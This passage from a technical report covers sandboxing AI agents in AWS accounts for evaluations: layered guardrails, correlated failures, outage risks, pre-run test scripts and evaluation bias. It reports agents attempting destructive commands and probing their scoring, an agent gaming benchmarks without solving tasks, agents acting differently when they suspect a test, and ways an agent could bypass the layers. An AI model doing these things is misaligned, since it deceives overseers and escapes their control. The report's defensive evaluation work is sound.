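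*InfraBench* has better data on ordinary infrastructure work. It gave agents full control of test machines and set them 12 repair and deployment tasks, none of which involved managed cloud services. Each of 18 combinations of agent software and model attempted every task three times. The agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 38.9 percent of the checks on cleanup. All 18 combinations left some cleanup undone, so an operator can't leave teardown to the agent even when it behaves well.

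*InfraBench* also used a language model to search the logs for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or about one in 600, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to examine the scoring system. Flags only mark commands for a person to check, so some of the 27 may have been harmless, and the model may have missed others. Even this low rate matters in a long run, because the PocketOS agent did its damage with a single command, and an agent working at the pace AWS recorded on its decoy server would send about four such commands in six hours.

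## Where the layers share a weakness

The example agent's account can have nine kinds of guardrail, counting the empty account itself. Most reduce a harm without preventing it. In this table, "prevents" means the layer stops the harm before it happens if configured correctly, and "limits" means some of the harm can still occur.

| Layer | Spending | Survival after the run | Reach into other accounts | Harm to third parties | Loss or leakage of data |
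|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty account with no trusted links | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Nothing | Limits |
| SCPs on regions, services and purchases | Prevents purchases, limits the rest | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits |
| Permissions boundary | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits |
| Expiring credentials | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Nothing | Limits |
| Egress controls, including RCPs | Limits | Limits | Limits | Prevents, if every route is closed | Limits |
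| Service quotas | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Nothing |
| Budget alarms | Reports | Reports | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Activity alerts with a shut-off | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Teardown | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Nothing |

Of these layers, only the egress controls can prevent an attack on a third party. A quota of 5 vCPUs reduces the size of a traffic flood but doesn't stop a break-in from one machine, and a shut-off starts only after the attack has begun.

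### The arithmetic of independent failures

The usual argument for using several layers is that their failure rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of each layer's probability of missing it. This rule applies only to layers that act against the same harm, so a budget alarm does not help protect someone else's server.

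Suppose, with invented numbers, that three policies should each stop the agent from sending a confidential file to a stranger's account, and that each fails in 5 percent of runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

**0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125**

This is 0.0125 percent, or one run in 8,000. Now add a common cause, a single fault that disables all three policies at once, in 2 percent of runs. If c is the probability of the common cause and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the other failure rates, the total is

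**c + (1 − c)m₁m₂m₃ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201**

The agent can now send the file in about one run in 50. No improvement to the three policies can bring the figure below 2 percent. A fourth policy with the same 5 percent failure rate and the same common cause would lower it only from 2.012 to 2.001 percent. A layer that fails in 30 percent of runs but is unaffected by the common cause would lower it to 0.6 percent.

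Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together in one of ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in one of ten cases if their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique whose failures don't coincide with those of the others.

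Layers can also fail together without a single fault, because some situations are difficult for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for software and its testers that also fits two guardrails. If a and b are the layers' failure probabilities in a given situation, and nothing else connects them, both fail with probability

**E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)**

E is the average over all situations, and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the layers tend to fail in the same ones. For example, a service that AWS launched last month can get past both layers, because an SCP written as a deny-list doesn't mention it and aws-nuke may not be able to delete it. Suppose one run in ten uses such a service, and that the SCP and the teardown each fail in 41 percent of those runs and 1 percent of the others. Each then fails in 5 percent of all runs, and both fail in 1.69 percent,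 nearly seven times the 0.25 percent expected if the failures were independent.

A very low combined failure rate is also hard to confirm. After n rehearsals without a failure, an operator can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Sixty clean rehearsals would support a rate of 5 percent for one layer, but a combined rate of 0.0125 percent would take 24,000. In practice, operators get such a low figure by assuming that the layers fail independently.

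### One management account

In the example, the SCPs, the RCPs, the setting that blocks internet gateways, the budget and the emergency policy all come from the management account. An agent that obtained administrator credentials for that account could weaken most of the layers in the table. The container's network rules would still apply, because they don't depend on AWS.

The management account also has less protection than the accounts below it, because SCPs and RCPs don't apply there. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* therefore recommends keeping resources in other accounts and reviewing who controls the management account's email address, password, phone number and second sign-in factor every month or quarter. Organizations that customers create in the AWS console after July 10, 2026 automatically get an SCP that denies leaving the organization or closing an account.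 An evaluator who creates a separate test organization with a script has to attach this SCP themselves.

The operator-admin role inside the sandbox account is another common cause of failure across the layers. It is exempt from the SCPs that protect the log and the operator's roles, and from the region restriction, the end-of-run deadline and the emergency policy, so anyone who assumes the role can bypass all five. The operator could instead create one role for cleaning up other regions and another for managing the log, each exempt only from the statements that would block its own job. The operator would then have more roles to protect, but less damage would follow if one were compromised.

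### One permission system

SCPs, RCPs, permissions boundaries and session policies are separate documents, but IAM evaluates them all. According to AWS, IAM must authorize every operation. A defect in IAM could therefore let a request past all of them, and AWS's testing rules don't allow customers to look for such a defect.

An outage is a more ordinary risk. IAM's single control plane for all commercial regions is in Virginia and copies policy changes to each region. If the connection to Oregon fails, IAM there can keep checking requests against its own copy, but the operator might not be able to change permissions, and recent changes might not have reached Oregon. AWS's *Appendix A* describes the same pattern for Organizations, the service behind SCPs. Existing policies keep working, but requests to attach new ones may fail. Meanwhile, a region's STS endpoint can keep issuing temporary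 credentials for at least 24 hours, so the agent could keep working while the operator was unable to attach the emergency policy.

| Way of stopping the agent | During such an outage |
|---|---|
| Stopping the harness, so that credentials expire | Works |
| End-of-run SCP attached before the run | Works |
| Stopping a machine in Oregon | Probably works |
| Attaching the emergency SCP | May fail |
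| Revoking the agent's sessions | May fail |
| Deleting storage buckets | May fail |

The last row is included because creating and deleting buckets depends on Virginia, according to AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*. Confining an agent to Oregon has an advantage over confining it to Virginia, where one regional outage could affect its machines, the policies and the cleanup.

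AWS advises customers to design recovery plans that need no policy changes, for example by writing policies that check session tags. For the example agent, an SCP could deny machine launches to every session without the tag `phase=build`. To revoke that permission, the harness would omit the tag when it later renewed the agent's credential, and the agent could no longer start machines once its current credential expired. The SCP would also have to stop the agent from putting the tag on roles it creates.

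### One team with one list

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. It repeated a 1986 experiment but replaced the human programmers with AI coding agents, each asked to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, but all worked from the same specification. The 48 programs that passed a first screening were run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

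Redundancy still helped. When the programs voted in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The experiment tested software, not cloud policies, but a team's list of forbidden actions is also a specification. If the list omits an action, the SCP, permissions boundary and test script based on the list will probably all omit that action too.

Giving the layers to different teams may not solve this. Ghanem argues that two teams can share blind spots if they use the same language model, or models trained on the same public code. A person who reads a machine's verdict before forming their own view is not independent of it either. This matters for AWS's published design for managing organization policies, where a language model summarizes each change and a person then approves it. The approver would do better to read the policy before the summary.

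Layers are more useful when they react to the same mistake in opposite ways. If the team forgets a service, an SCP written as a deny-list leaves it open, but a container firewall written as an allow-list blocks it. Ghanem cites earlier theoretical work showing that layers built with deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent layers would. The container's allow-list doesn't cover machines the agent starts in the account, so those need their own.

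### Checks before a run

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* advises teams to write down, before each test, what is in scope and what is off limits. The operator can turn the off-limits list into a script of requests that must fail. The script should run in the agent's container with credentials from the real harness, because a test under another role would check different policies.

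| Request | What should block it |
|---|---|
| Start a small machine in Frankfurt | Region SCP |
| Start an m5.4xlarge machine in Oregon | Machine-type SCP |
| Stop a spare log named operator-test | Log-protection SCP |
| Create a role without agent-boundary | Permissions boundary |
| Take on the role operator-admin | Session policy and boundary |
| Write an empty file to `run-0417-test`, a bucket in another of the operator's accounts | Data-transfer SCP |
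| Open a web page that is not on the allow-list | Container firewall |

Each test request should do little damage if it succeeds. EC2 has a dry-run option that checks permissions without starting a machine. Testers should use a simulation to check the ban on purchases, because a real attempt to buy a Savings Plan could succeed.

Overlapping layers make these results harder to interpret. If the SCP and the permissions boundary both forbid an edit to agent-boundary, a refusal shows only that at least one of them works. The operator can repeat the request in a second test account with one of the two removed. AWS recommends testing SCPs in a separate organizational unit and moving accounts into it one at a time or in small numbers.

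An operator can use the policy simulator to make this comparison without a second account. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* explains that users can include or exclude individual policies, so the operator can check whether AWS would still refuse a request if a layer were missing. *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features* (Akaike, 2026) explains that, before a July 2026 update, the simulator misjudged SCPs with conditions, which include nearly all region restrictions. When Akaike tested an SCP that permitted only Tokyo, the simulator correctly denied a request to Virginia and allowed the same request in Tokyo. Akaike had to run the test from the command line, because the console can't set a requested region when only an SCP refers to it.

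Besides leaving out RCPs, the simulator may differ from live behavior for private endpoint policies and role chaining, AWS says. The example harness relies on role chaining to get the agent's credentials. AWS recommends checking the results in the live environment, so simulation can reduce the number of real requests needed for testing but can't eliminate them.

A trial shut-off should begin with a real signal. The operator can lower the spending threshold to a few cents, start a cheap machine and time every step until the last charge ends. If the signal comes from AWS Budgets, the trial has to begin a day or more before the run. The trial is worth repeating without the shut-off program's permission to attach policies, as if Organizations were unavailable, to see whether staff can still stop the harness and the machine.

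To test the teardown, someone who didn't configure the cleanup should fill the account with resources, including at least one from each permitted service, and keep a private list of them. If the cleanup misses 3 of 60, its miss rate is 5 percent for that sample. Ghanem suggests a similar comparison for software testers, between flaws the builder made and flaws someone else planted. If a cleanup removes every resource its author planted but misses some that a colleague planted, it has been tuned to what its author expected.

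The last check is for stray credentials. A script inside the container can search its environment variables, shared folders and reachable servers, and confirm that the only identity available is operator-agent. AWS recommends using dedicated credentials for security tests and replacing them after each assessment. The management-account credentials that aws-bench requires should be kept on a different computer from the container.

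### Refused actions and measured ability

A guardrail that blocks a required step can make a capable agent look incapable, as in the two-region task described earlier. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*. When a cloud request fails, the caller often has to guess whether the cause was outdated information, a used-up quota or a conflict with another operation. In their example, one agent tries to delete a virtual machine while another is replacing it. The request fails, and the first agent keeps retrying until it deletes the replacement. An evaluator who saw only the deletion might conclude that the agent was reckless.

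AWS's permission errors are clearer than that, because they usually include the type of policy responsible. The evaluator can use them to estimate a range for the agent's ability. Suppose an agent completes a task in 40 of 100 runs, and in 15 of the 60 failures AWS refused a legitimate step. Without those refusals, the agent would have succeeded in between 40 and 55 runs.

In an evaluation of misbehavior, a program that checks only the account's final state would miss refused attempts, so the evaluator should count them from the log. The log still doesn't show what the agent would have done next if a refused request had succeeded. A tightly restricted account can therefore show whether an agent starts to misbehave, but not how far it would go.

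### Signs of a test

The agent can find many hints that it is in a test. Its session is called run-0417, it may carry the tag AccessType=AI, and the account is empty. Refusals by an SCP are a weaker hint, because ordinary companies use SCPs too.

These hints could bias the results in either direction. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. It may also treat real systems as part of the exercise, as Claude models did in Anthropic's misconfigured runs. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed amount to the misbehavior rate.

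Neutral names would be an easy improvement. The operator's prefix could be "platform-" instead of "operator-", as long as every policy and cleanup filter changes with it. AWS says that a test environment should resemble production closely enough for valid findings, and suggests imitating outside services when the test doesn't need the real ones. Realistic but invented customer records would make the account less conspicuous without putting anyone's data at risk.

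An evaluator can also run the same task in two accounts with different visible restrictions and compare how often agents attempt something forbidden. If the rates are 5 percent and 10 percent, the evaluator needs more than 400 runs in each account to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Tighter and looser accounts

The main argument for a tightly restricted account is that some harms are irreversible. Restrictions can also make scores more trustworthy, because an agent with broad permissions has more opportunities to interfere with its own scoring. InfoQ reports that researchers at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored nearly perfectly on several prominent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

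A looser account tests the agent's ability more fairly and better shows how it would behave in a company's normal environment. It also gives the operator fewer policies to get wrong and is less likely to provoke misbehavior by making a task impossible.

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do unsupervised: the consequences of an error, whether someone can reverse it, how quickly a decision is needed, how easily someone can check the result, and exposure to attackers. These criteria support loosening limits on regions and machine sizes, but not on internet access. An extra region or a larger machine costs a calculable sum, appears in the log and can be deleted, while internet access exposes strangers to harm that the operator can't undo.

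An evaluator can start with the tight version, read the refusals from a few runs, and then remove the restrictions that blocked legitimate work, one at a time. Allowing a second full region would raise the example agent's maximum spending on small machines from about $3 to $6 over the six hours, including an hour for the shut-off. Nobody can calculate a similar maximum for the harm an agent could do with open internet access, so the egress limits should stay in place while the agent holds AWS credentials.
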